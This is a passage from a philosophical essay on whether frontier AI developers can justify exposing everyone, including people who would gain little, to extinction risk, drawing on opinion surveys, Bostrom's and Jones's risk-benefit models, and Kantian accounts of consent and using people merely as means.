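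Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection, a person exposed to the risk can compare her position with other people's. She can object that she gets little and that others could have given her more while giving up little themselves. Kant's test of possible agreement, which he applied to a war tax, is looser. An arrangement can be a bad bargain for her and still be one that a whole people could agree to, so the division of gains would fail the test only if it were very lopsided or unfair in a particular way.

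These versions can give different answers about the same person. A gravely ill man might have a strong self-interested reason to accept the risk and still say no because he fears for his grandchildren. Even if most people say no in a survey, their refusal may not be reasonable.

### What people say when someone asks

Surveys are the best evidence on what people would say. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the largest recent one on superintelligence. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, gave respondents a short description of terms such as "superhuman AI" before asking when, if ever, developers should build it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down the answers. In February 2026 the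 institute ran another survey, in which likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives the result on superintelligence.

| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Superhuman AI: 30% said never develop it, 34% only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled |
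| Same survey | same | Expert-level AI: 17% said never, 40% only once proven safe and controllable |
| Same survey | same | 5% wanted either kind developed "as quickly as possible" |
| Future of Life Institute, 19 to 20 February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | 69% favoured a conditional prohibition on superintelligence |
| YouGov, March 2025 | US adults | 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race |
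| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | US adults | 44% expected AI to do more harm than good, 38% the opposite |

The institute has a stake in these results, because it published the 2025 survey alongside a public statement against superintelligence. Its president, Max Tegmark, told reporters that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). He got that figure by counting everyone who did not choose the fastest option as an opponent of the race. The YouGov and Quinnipiac surveys, which the institute cites but did not design, found a more divided public. The results are compatible, though, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want proof of safety first. The rise from 64% to 69% is weak evidence of a trend, because the two surveys used different questions and samples.

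Stark distinguishes hypothetical consent from a real promise about a hypothetical situation, such as agreeing to drive a friend to the airport if her car is still being repaired. The 34% of survey respondents who would allow superhuman AI after confirmation of its safety gave something like such a promise, although answering a survey does not authorise anyone to do anything. Nobody has met their condition yet, and a developer who cited their answer as support would be leaving that condition out.

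None of the options in the table mentions who would gain, so the surveys don't show how many people would change their minds if everyone received a share. They do offer some hints. Respondents rated the concentration of power, human extinction and enfeeblement among the strongest reasons not to develop advanced AI, and solving major problems and creating abundance among the strongest reasons to develop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that majorities thought the benefits were good reasons to develop it and the risks good reasons not to, but that just under one in ten supported developing expert-level AI under current conditions. Many people who see large benefits therefore still do not accept the present arrangement.

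The accompanying statement, launched on 22 October 2025, is the call for a conditional ban on superintelligence mentioned earlier. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that its signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute showed a count of 134,015 beside the statement. This is apparently the number of signatures, which would be about one for every 60,000 people alive. The signers resemble a conscious patient who has said no, so a guess about what they would have said is irrelevant.

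Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that nobody building these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that the institute had, but the 2,000 people it asked were all Americans. Their country has the largest share of the gains, so their answers are a poor guide to what people in Azerbaijan would say. People who expect less from AI might be more reluctant to accept the risk, or people with more urgent needs might be more willing.

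### Why everyone cannot have a veto

If hypothetical consent is so uncertain, requiring actual consent may seem simpler. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and asks the passengers whether he should. They say no, and their refusal decides the matter. Häggström points out that Altman has asked very few of the world's eight billion people, or perhaps none, for their consent.

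A taxi can work this way, but a large project would run into the same stalemate as driving. Häggström, drawing on a 2006 paper by Hansson, adds that a universal veto would have halted the technological progress that made much of the world richer. Hansson thinks we should not call a procedure informed consent if people may not refuse, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström suggests that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, may be the closest comparison to advanced AI in this literature, because it too could affect nearly everyone.

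A universal veto could also block attempts to stop the race. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban the largest AI training runs, potentially for decades. They accept that this would mean giving up some beneficial AI. A dying patient who hoped for a cure from those systems could refuse the treaty, just as the girl could refuse the race. If the race and the treaty both needed everyone's consent, neither would be permissible, although one or the other has to happen. A critic could reply that endangering people requires their consent but withholding a possible rescue does not. That is plausible, since a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to decline, though it is a separate moral claim.

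When nobody can have a veto, showing that everyone has good reason to agree can look like the next best option. Thomas Nagel, whom Stark quotes, defended this approach for political systems, because people grow up under a state they did not choose and most cannot leave. He thought that showing they all have sufficient reason to accept the system was as close as we can come to making it voluntary. Premise 4 applies the same standard to frontier AI, but people have always lived without superintelligence and cannot easily do without some political system. The impracticality of getting consent is a better excuse for an arrangement people need than for one they could collectively decline.

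Häggström thinks the companies need democratic consent from the population as a whole, which would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that none of this existed. Such a vote would partly meet Enoch's concern about sovereignty by giving people a say, but the losing side would still face the risk. The result would also depend on who could vote. American voters might approve a gamble that mostly benefits Americans. In a worldwide vote, the girl could take part once she was old enough, but people who expect to gain more than she does could still outvote her.

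## Whether the risk is worth taking for each person exposed

A worldwide vote would show how many people accept the risk, but premise 4 requires each person to have sufficient reason to accept it. If only her own interests count, she has sufficient reason when the probability of catastrophe is below her break-even risk, the probability at which her expected gain from frontier AI equals her expected loss. Someone with a break-even risk of 10% should accept a 5% chance of extinction and refuse a 20% chance.

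Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who wrote about the girl in Azerbaijan, has since done this calculation for the average person in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counted only the interests of people already alive and concluded that even a high probability of extinction is often worth accepting.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Critics have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to heart surgery on a man whose advanced heart disease will probably kill him within months. The bypass operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he will live many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks we are all in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within a few decades. He thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so never building it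 would also mean deaths that it could have prevented.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it.

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide, and the median age is a little over 30.
2. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.
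3. The launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, so remaining life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
4. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom also tried a much smaller benefit, in which success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the break-even risk would rise to 66.7% for this smaller benefit and 98.6% for the larger one.

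Most people differ from the heart patient in two important ways. He has months to live, while the girl may have 65 years. He also knows he will benefit if the operation succeeds, because the surgeon is operating on him. In the model, everyone is equally certain to benefit from success, and this assumption matters a great deal to the objection from the mismatch.

### How long it is worth waiting

Comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all makes the gamble look better than it is, because waiting might make it safer. Bostrom therefore asked how long it would be worth delaying. In his model, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best delay is

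t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of extinction if the launch happened today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the bracketed expression is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

With a starting risk of 20% and safety research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. The formula implies that, at this rate of progress, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 18.6%, because after that they lose more life by waiting than the extra safety is worth.

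The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the answer depends on the assumptions. The rows below all use the same rate of safety progress, and each adds one assumption to the row above it.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People value each later year 3% less | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
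| Life after success is twice as good | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years lose value as life gets longer | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even in the last row, where the starting risk is 50%, the recommended launch comes when the chance of killing everyone is still about one in five. If safety research made no progress, an immediate launch would be the best choice under the model based on years of life alone, even at a 95% risk, because waiting would not reduce the risk.

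Bostrom thinks safety research will move fastest just after developers have a system they can study directly. He advises them to reach the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his eight scenarios with a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is never longer than 1.3 years. He also lists ways a badly designed pause could do harm, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

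In the version he posted online, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The general pattern is more useful. When success would give everyone more than a thousand years of life, almost any loss looks small by comparison, so people should accept large risks to achieve it.

### Adding the chance of receiving the benefits

Bostrom recognises that the best time to launch differs from person to person. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. He also notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and the people who carry out a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory". But he leaves questions about who gains outside the scope of his paper.

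For the girl, that is the main question. Adding her access (the chance that the benefits reach her) to his simplest model takes only one more variable. Neither the formula below nor the figures that follow from it are Bostrom's. Let L be remaining life expectancy with the benefits, and let a be her access. If she misses out, she still has 40 years. Her life expectancy after a successful launch is then 40 + a × (L − 40), and her break-even risk is

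1 − 40 / (40 + a × (L − 40)).

| Access | Break-even risk if the benefit is 1,400 years | Break-even risk if the benefit is 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the benefit is 1,400 years, a shareholder with 100% access and a villager with 1% access both have a self-interested reason to accept a 3% chance of extinction. Unequal access alone therefore doesn't rule out hypothetical consent based on self-interest. But a villager whose share is close to zero has no such reason, because they bear the same risk as the shareholder for almost no benefit.

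How much access a person needs to justify the risk depends mostly on how large the benefits are. Someone with 40 years left who faces a 3% risk needs only about a 0.09% chance of access if success would let her live 1,400 more years, but about 6% if it would let her live 60. If the girl has 65 years left rather than 40, her break-even risk at 1% access falls from 25% to 17% if success would give her 1,400 years, and from 0.5% to 0.3% if it would add 20 years to her life. Defenders of frontier AI can fairly say that a very small chance of an enormous benefit is valuable, but they then have to defend both the size of the benefit and the chance that it reaches her, and there is little evidence about either.

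Some people have no positive break-even risk. Suppose success would reduce a woman's life expectancy from 40 years to 35, because she would lose her job and then her access to a doctor. Her break-even risk is 1 − 40/35, or about −14%, which means that she should refuse even if the chance of extinction were zero. A small chance of the main benefits may not change this. Suppose she has a 1% chance of receiving them and would otherwise lose two years of life. If the benefits would raise her life expectancy to 1,400 years, she can accept a risk of up to 22.5%. If they would raise it to only 60 years, she should still refuse any risk.

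Premise 4 applies to each person, so the largest risk that could pass the test is the lowest break-even risk anyone has. Among eight billion people, somebody will always have a break-even risk of zero. For example, a man who will die next week can expect nothing from superintelligence, however fairly others divide the gains. It would be odd if his case alone made the project wrong, since he has very little to lose. The objection is more serious if millions of people have many years to lose and almost no access, which could easily be true under the mismatch.

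Access also affects how long a person should want to wait. In Bostrom's model, a person should stop waiting when the risk falls to her break-even risk multiplied by m₀/(m₀ + r), a factor of about 0.19 when safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Someone with 100% access should want to launch when the risk falls to 18.6%, and someone with 1% access when it falls to 4.9%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first would wait 9.4 years and the second about 22. So a developer and a villager can disagree about the speed of development even if both stand to gain in the end, and the developer decides how fast to go.

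Unequal access weakens Bostrom's argument that helping the worst off favours an earlier launch. Suppose a poor person has 35 years left and a 1% chance of receiving the benefits, while a rich person has 45 years left and a 100% chance. The poor person has fewer years to lose, but her break-even risk is only about 28%, compared with about 97% for the rich person. Bostrom's argument works for the poor only if they receive the benefits about as reliably as the rich do.

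### Whether extra years are worth as much as earlier ones

The high break-even figures depend on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about things further in the future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3% a year, his formula implies that the break-even risk for someone with full access falls from 97% to about 44%.

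Discounting matters much more for people with little access. At 1% access, a 3% discount rate cuts the break-even risk from 25% to about 0.8%. To accept a 3% risk of extinction, a person would need access of about 3.9% instead of 0.09%. If hypothetical consent is supposed to reflect a person's interests as she sees them, it is hard to justify overruling her discount rate, even though one can reasonably call discounting one's own future short-sighted.

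People may also value extra years less as their lives get longer. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He models this with a curve from health economics studies, under which a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. Applied to his simplest model, this curve lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93% for someone with full access, but from 25% to about 11% for someone with 1% access. It is unknown whether the curve holds for a life of 1,400 years, because nobody has lived that long.

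The economist Charles Jones studied a similar problem, but started from income instead of years of life. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) analyzes when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. An earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), considers AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling a person's spending adds the same amount of welfare however rich she is. When γ is 2 or more, welfare can't rise above a fixed limit, however much she spends.

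| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited spending at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figures are the highest extinction risks worth accepting in each case. When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already live comfortably can buy little more that matters as much as staying alive. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger one. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both affect survival. In both his model and Bostrom's, therefore, the self-interested case for taking large risks depends mainly on medicine.

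Jones's model gives everyone the same gains. If a person had only a 10% chance of sharing in them, the 29% figure would fall to about 4% and the 4.9% figure to about 0.5%. Jones points out that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on much higher living standards, because extra money is worth more to them. That gives the girl a reason to accept more risk, but only if the money or the medicine reaches her. Ordinary economic growth might be more likely to reach her than treatments against ageing, but it would justify a much smaller risk.

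The starting point of 40 years is also questionable, because medicine might extend life considerably without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. If the average person could expect another 100 years that way, the break-even risk at 1% access would fall from 25% to about 11.5%. Bostrom tested a sharp fall in death rates before the launch and found that it lengthened the best pause, in one scenario from 1.3 years to 6.3. An online commenter complained that Bostrom treated this as a side case and never estimated how likely it was. That criticism seems fair, because the comparison with surgery assumes that no safer treatment is coming.

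### People who care about more than their own lives

If the benefit is 1,400 years, an old man with 10 years left and 1% access has a break-even risk of about 58%. His granddaughter, with 70 years left and the same access, has a break-even risk of about 16%. If he cares about her life as much as his own, he should accept a risk of no more than about 25%. If she cares equally about his, her figure rises to 25%. Bostrom suggests that concern for older and younger relatives might roughly cancel out.

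That may be right for relatives who are alive now. It is less convincing for people who hope that humanity will continue after them, because no equally strong concern favors taking the risk. A man who dies at 80 can expect his family, country and language to outlive him, but extinction would end all three. In both cases, the life-expectancy figures include only the years of life he loses.

One online commenter tested how much concern for future generations matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is then after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32% and life expectancy is about 774 years. A person willing to give up a tenth of that could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be about 16%, half of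 what she should accept if she considered only her own life expectancy.

But caring about future people can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's model, when AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the planner gives more weight to the future. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. These figures are for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, so we can infer little from them about what any one person would agree to. Jones notes that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although each individual's risk of dying is the same. Taking that view into account could lower his figures.

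Häggström, who argued that the companies need democratic consent, reacted angrily to Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and measures their well-being while mostly ignoring what they want. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, few would say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but the surveys of Americans described earlier lend it some support.

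A defender of Bostrom could say that people who refuse such a gamble are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and rejects it when the gamble has a 95% chance of killing everyone. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A commenter on the paper made a related point about the comparison with surgery, in which a planner chooses when to operate and the patient's wishes play no part.

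In an online reply to similar objections, Bostrom said he would not endorse counting only existing people's interests as his overall view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that working out its consequences separately is useful. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it limits how much the paper can support a developer's case, which would need to take all the relevant considerations into account.

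### Fates worse than death

The worst outcome in Bostrom's model is immediate death, and he assigns a positive value to every year of life before and after a successful launch. A commenter thought this left out the most worrying possibility, that powerful people could control superintelligence and use it to rule everyone else forever. Others replied that rulers who no longer needed anyone's labour would have little reason to mistreat people, and that most of them would probably be merely selfish. Nobody in that exchange had much evidence.

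Even a small chance of such an outcome could change the calculation for people with little access. Suppose a woman has a 1% chance of 1,400 good years and a 1% chance of 1,400 years of servitude, each as bad as an ordinary year is good. The good outcome adds 13.6 years to her expected total and the bad one subtracts 14.4, so she has no positive break-even risk. The same 1% chance of servitude would barely change the calculation for a shareholder who is otherwise certain of the good outcome. He might also have a reason to discount her fear, since people in his position would hold the power.

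### Whether a good bet for everyone is enough

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his model can also represent the share of people superintelligence is expected to kill. One commenter argued that this undermines his approach. On the simplest model, a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years of life would be as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. If developers chose the survivors by lot, each person's expected remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. The commenter thinks nearly everyone would find this plan horrifying, and that anyone who cares about future generations should find Bostrom's gamble even worse, because the plan would leave some people alive to rebuild.

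Before anyone knows the outcome, the plan is a good bet for each person. If hypothetical consent required only a good bet, everyone would have sufficient reason to agree to the plan. But most people would conclude that a good bet is not enough to justify killing someone. So even a defender who could show that the actual risk to the girl is below her break-even risk would still have to explain why her expected gain justifies endangering her.

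Bostrom replied that he never meant 97% to be an acceptable level of risk. The simplest model shows only that, on its assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. He added that his later models are also incomplete, and the paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. He also suggested that the lottery might be worse than the gamble because actively killing people may be different from allowing technology to progress, and because equal chances can produce very unequal outcomes.

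The distinction between killing and allowing deaths does more to justify a government's decision not to ban superintelligence than a company's decision to build it, because the company would be creating the dangerous system itself. Bostrom's point about unequal outcomes also applies if superintelligence succeeds. In a group where 1% of people have access, the other 99% would have been exposed to the risk of extinction and would receive none of the main benefits.

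## Whether the people exposed can share the developers' purpose

Kantians have a reason to think that a good bet is not enough to justify exposing people to a risk. Kant explained what is wrong with a false promise by considering whether the victim could agree to the treatment and share the deceiver's purpose, not by adding up what the victim stood to gain or lose.

Sharing a purpose is different from profiting from it. A donor can share a hospital's purpose of treating sick children without needing treatment there, and a shareholder can profit from a company whose products she thinks are worthless. So whether people benefit from frontier AI doesn't determine whether they share the purpose for which its developers endanger them.

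### Kant's remark about the lender

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant used the example of a borrower who promises to repay a loan although he knows he will not be able to. Kant wrote that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him" and so cannot "contain the end of this action". To contain someone's end is to have their purpose as your own. Much of the modern debate about using people merely as means comes from this passage, according to the philosopher Samuel Kerstein's *Treating Persons as Means* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

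A person can agree to how someone treats them without sharing that person's purpose, or share the purpose without agreeing to the treatment. A woman may agree to lend her brother money for a motorbike while hoping that he never buys one. Someone else may want researchers to cure cancer and still refuse to take part in their drug trial.

Samuel Kahn's *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* treats consenting to an action and containing its end as separate conditions. Kahn suggests that philosophers have concentrated on consent partly because it is familiar, while it is unclear what containing an end involves. He also thinks that "consent" mistranslates Kant's verb, *einstimmen*, which is closer to "align" or "attune". In 16 of the 20 passages he collected where Kant uses the verb or a related word, he found that "consent" would be strained or nonsensical. It does make sense in a remark about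 laws to which a whole people could not possibly agree. If Kahn is right about the verb, the lender's problem may be mainly that his aims and the borrower's cannot fit together, rather than that he gave no permission. Kahn also doubts that any general condition, about consent or anything else, can settle when one person merely uses another.

The two parts of Kant's remark also have different consequences for the mismatch. Onora O'Neill reads the part about agreement to mean that a person can agree to something only if her refusal would stop it. A mugger's victim cannot agree in this sense, because the mugger will take the money even if the victim refuses. The girl in Azerbaijan cannot agree to extinction risk either. On O'Neill's reading, the unequal division of the gains makes no difference, because she still could not agree if she received an equal share or the largest share of anyone.

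That reading has trouble with ordinary cases. A jogger who collapses in a park cannot refuse resuscitation, but a passer-by who revives her does nothing wrong. One could blame only people who themselves made refusal impossible. That would excuse the passer-by but perhaps not the AI companies, since they create a danger from which they cannot exempt anyone. Kerstein objects that this would also condemn a man who misleads his sister-in-law about a surprise party because she cannot keep a secret. Who gains is more likely to matter for the other part of Kant's remark, about sharing the purpose.

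### When someone cannot share a purpose

On the purpose-sharing reading, you use a person merely as a means if she cannot share the purpose for which you use her. Two people share a purpose when both are trying, or have chosen to try, to achieve it. The word "cannot" is hard to interpret here, and Kerstein examines three possible meanings.

One meaning is that sharing the purpose would be a contradiction. A lender who wanted the borrower to keep the money would be making a gift, not a loan. But on this meaning, even a robbery victim might be able to share the robber's purpose. Kerstein imagines a gunman who demands $100 from a passer-by who doesn't recognise him and was already planning to give him $100. The passer-by shares the aim of getting the money to this man, but the gunman is still mugging him. The girl could likewise want Amazon's shareholders to get richer without contradicting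 herself, so she has no complaint under this meaning.

Christine Korsgaard suggested instead that a person cannot share your purpose if your behaviour prevents her from choosing whether to contribute to it. The borrower who makes a false promise does this to the lender by hiding his intentions. Kerstein's counterexample is a group of lost hikers who secretly follow a more experienced man down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. They deny him the choice, but it seems harsh to say that they wrong him. Lina Papadaki avoids this problem by counting only cases where the person has a right to make the choice. For frontier AI, the question would then be whether the girl has a right to a say in it, and the division of the gains would again be irrelevant.

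Kerstein's third version relies on a principle of Kant's that philosophers call the hypothetical imperative. If you are pursuing an end, you must take the necessary means that are in your power or give up the end. It would be irrational, for example, to go on trying to buy a house while giving your niece the money you know you need for the deposit. A person then cannot share your purpose if two things are true:

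1. She has an aim of her own that she could not rationally pursue while also pursuing yours.
2. She would be unwilling to give up that aim, even if she knew what your success would probably bring about.

Kerstein applies this to a doctor who plans to kill a healthy patient for his heart and lungs. The patient wants to attend his daughter's wedding, and he cannot rationally pursue both that and the doctor's plan. If he would not give up the wedding even to save other people's lives, he cannot share the doctor's purpose.

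The test applies to the proximate end, which is what the doctor aims to bring about directly by using the patient. Otherwise a good ultimate goal could excuse almost anything. A man who borrows money on a false promise might intend to spend it on curing cancer, which the lender also wants, but the lender still cannot share the man's aim of taking the money and never returning it.

### Profit, national dominance and cures

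Applying this test to frontier AI assumes that exposing someone to a risk can count as using her, which is disputed. Kleingeld (2024) holds in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* that a mine owner whose runoff poisons a neighbour's well uses the neighbour merely as a means only if he deliberately treats her property as a dump.

The test also needs an addition, because the doctor's success would certainly kill the patient, whereas a successful AI project would leave the girl alive, though extinction might happen along the way. So it also matters whether she could accept that risk for the sake of the purpose. A volunteer firefighter might run a 3% risk of death to save a child from a burning house but refuse to run it for a stranger's stamp collection, even if he wished the collector well.

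**Profit for shareholders** is like the stamp collection for someone who owns no shares. The girl could hope that investors do well, so she passes Kerstein's test, but it is hard to see why she would adopt their profit as an aim worth risking her life for. A worker whom the company's customers plan to replace fails the test, because the profit depends on her losing the job she wants to keep. A developer could reply that profit is only a means to research, since investors' money pays for it. That may be true, but then the girl would be sharing the purpose of the research, and whether she would adopt it would depend on what that purpose was.

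**One nation's dominance** is the hardest purpose for outsiders to share. A person who hopes that her country will run its own affairs cannot rationally work for another country's lasting supremacy, and most people would not give up that hope. This could be true even if the dominant country paid her generously. Meanwhile, a poor citizen of the dominant country might adopt the purpose out of patriotism and never receive any of the money. An outsider might prefer one state's dominance to that of a more brutal rival, but she would be choosing the lesser evil and would presumably drop the aim if neither state had to dominate.

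Almost anyone could share the purpose of making cures available to all, including people who would not benefit. A man who expects to die before the cures arrive can want them for his grandchildren. Medical research already depends on people like him. A volunteer who receives a placebo, for example, can still want the drug to work. Van der Graaf and Van Delden argued in *On using people merely as a means in clinical research* (2012) that researchers do not merely use participants who have sufficient reasons to consent and can share the researchers' ends.

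The words "available to all" matter. If only people in rich countries could afford the cures, the girl could still adopt the developers' purpose, as people sometimes give money to hospitals abroad that they will never visit. But it is much harder to share the purpose of a hospital that would refuse to treat you. Concentrated gains therefore weaken even the best purpose a developer can offer, because it becomes curing some people at everyone's risk.

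Even universal cures are an ultimate end, like the borrower's cancer research. The companies' direct aim is to build more capable systems soon, without waiting for the people exposed to agree. The girl could want the cures and reject that plan. In Bostrom's model, a villager with little access should want a later launch than someone with full access. Both could hope to end ageing and still disagree about whether a company may launch this decade, just as the patient might want the doctor to save lives but object to losing his heart.

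Derek Parfit's test, which Kerstein also discusses, is easier for the developers to pass. Parfit suggested that we do not use people merely as means if we treat them only in ways they have sufficient reasons to accept. For him, these include impartial reasons, such as saving strangers' lives. Premise 4 of the objection also requires sufficient reason, so if Parfit is right, universal cures might satisfy it even for people who would die before receiving any. But his test may permit too much. Saving five people might give a healthy man sufficient reason to agree to be killed for his organs, so the test might let a surgeon kill him even while he begged for his life, which few Kantians would accept.

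Developers may also have several purposes at once. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has both a charitable mission and a large stake in the company. One way to tell which purpose guides a developer is to imagine the two conflicting. If its managers would carry on unchanged after learning that a new system would cure diseases only in rich countries, then bringing cures to everyone was at most their hope, not their purpose. But their motives would not settle whether the project was permissible. Kleingeld had earlier defended this point, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, with Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges children the fair price because it is good for business. His poor motive does not make the price wrong. Managers could likewise produce medicine for everyone while caring only about money, or care deeply about the sick and still take a risk they had no right to take.

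### Bakers, chess players and consent

A baker sells bread to make a profit, and he does not wrong his customers even though most of them do not care whether he makes one. So it cannot be wrong simply to deal with people who do not share your purpose. This is a weak objection to Kerstein's version of the test, which concerns only purposes that a person cannot share, because a customer could easily want the bakery to prosper.

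Chess is a more serious problem. You and your opponent cannot both win, so to adopt your purpose she would have to aim at her own defeat, and she has no intention of giving up on winning. She therefore meets both conditions of the test, which implies that you use her merely as a means by playing well. Kerstein raises this objection himself, using two players competing to be the top player of the year. His earlier article, *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), gives the example of trying to win a tennis tournament.

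Neither the baker nor the chess player troubles us, because the customer chose to buy and the opponent chose to play. Suppose instead that the baker left a loaf on your doorstep every morning and took the price from your bank account, or that the chess player locked the door until his opponent finished the game. They would have the same purposes as before, but both would be doing something wrong because they lacked the other person's consent.

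| Person affected | Could she share the purpose? | Did she agree to the treatment? | Is the treatment wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's customer | yes, though she need not | yes | no |
| Chess opponent | no | yes | no |
| Lender who hears a false promise | no | only to a real loan | yes |
| Healthy patient killed for organs | saving lives, perhaps; losing his own, no | no | yes |
| The girl in Azerbaijan | depends on the purpose | no | in dispute |

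In the first four rows, the answer about agreement always matches the verdict, while the answer about purpose does not match it for the chess opponent. Four cases prove little, but Kleingeld has a more general argument for relying on actual consent. She thinks you use others merely as means unless, as a matter of moral principle, you make your use of them conditional on their genuine consent. They must consent to the particular use. A job applicant may approve of an employer's policy of offering fair terms and still turn down the job because another one pays better, and the employer cannot then make him work. By the same reasoning, a person who approves of curing disease has not thereby agreed to let a company endanger her to do it.

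Kleingeld also requires that the consent limit what the agent is prepared to do. She imagines a genocidal dictator who performs dangerous medical experiments on prisoners, one of whom happens to approve because he thinks the results will help humanity. His approval does not improve the dictator's conduct, because she would have used him anyway. A developer would have a similar problem if he found that everyone on Earth favoured frontier AI but would have gone ahead regardless. He would be far less wicked than the dictator, but he would have people's agreement only by luck, since nothing he did depended on it.

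Consent does not fully settle whether someone is wronged by being used, either. According to Kerstein, it seems implausible that you wrong a stranger by using his body, without asking, to keep the light out of your eyes. Kerstein also describes a poor mother who agrees to become a rich man's personal slave in return for her children's schooling. She understands the deal and he does not threaten her, yet many people would say that he merely uses her. The stranger's case helps developers only if the risk they impose is about as trivial as borrowing someone's shade. The mother's case suggests that even a signed agreement from the girl might not be enough if poverty had left her little choice.

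You can also respect an opponent without sharing her purpose. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, answering a question about two people who dislike each other and meet only for tennis, contrasted using someone as a mere means with treating her as a person whose dignity and permissible ends guide your conduct. Pogge (2006) warned that readings of Kant differ. On this reading, a chess player can want to win and still respect his opponent by keeping to the rules and letting her leave when she wants. A developer could similarly respect the girl by letting her interest in staying alive affect how fast he builds and when he stops.

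The companies resemble the players. OpenAI and Anthropic entered the race voluntarily, and neither wrongs the other just by trying to win. The girl is more like someone whose house the players have staked on the game without her consent. It would not help to tell her that competitors everywhere have conflicting aims.

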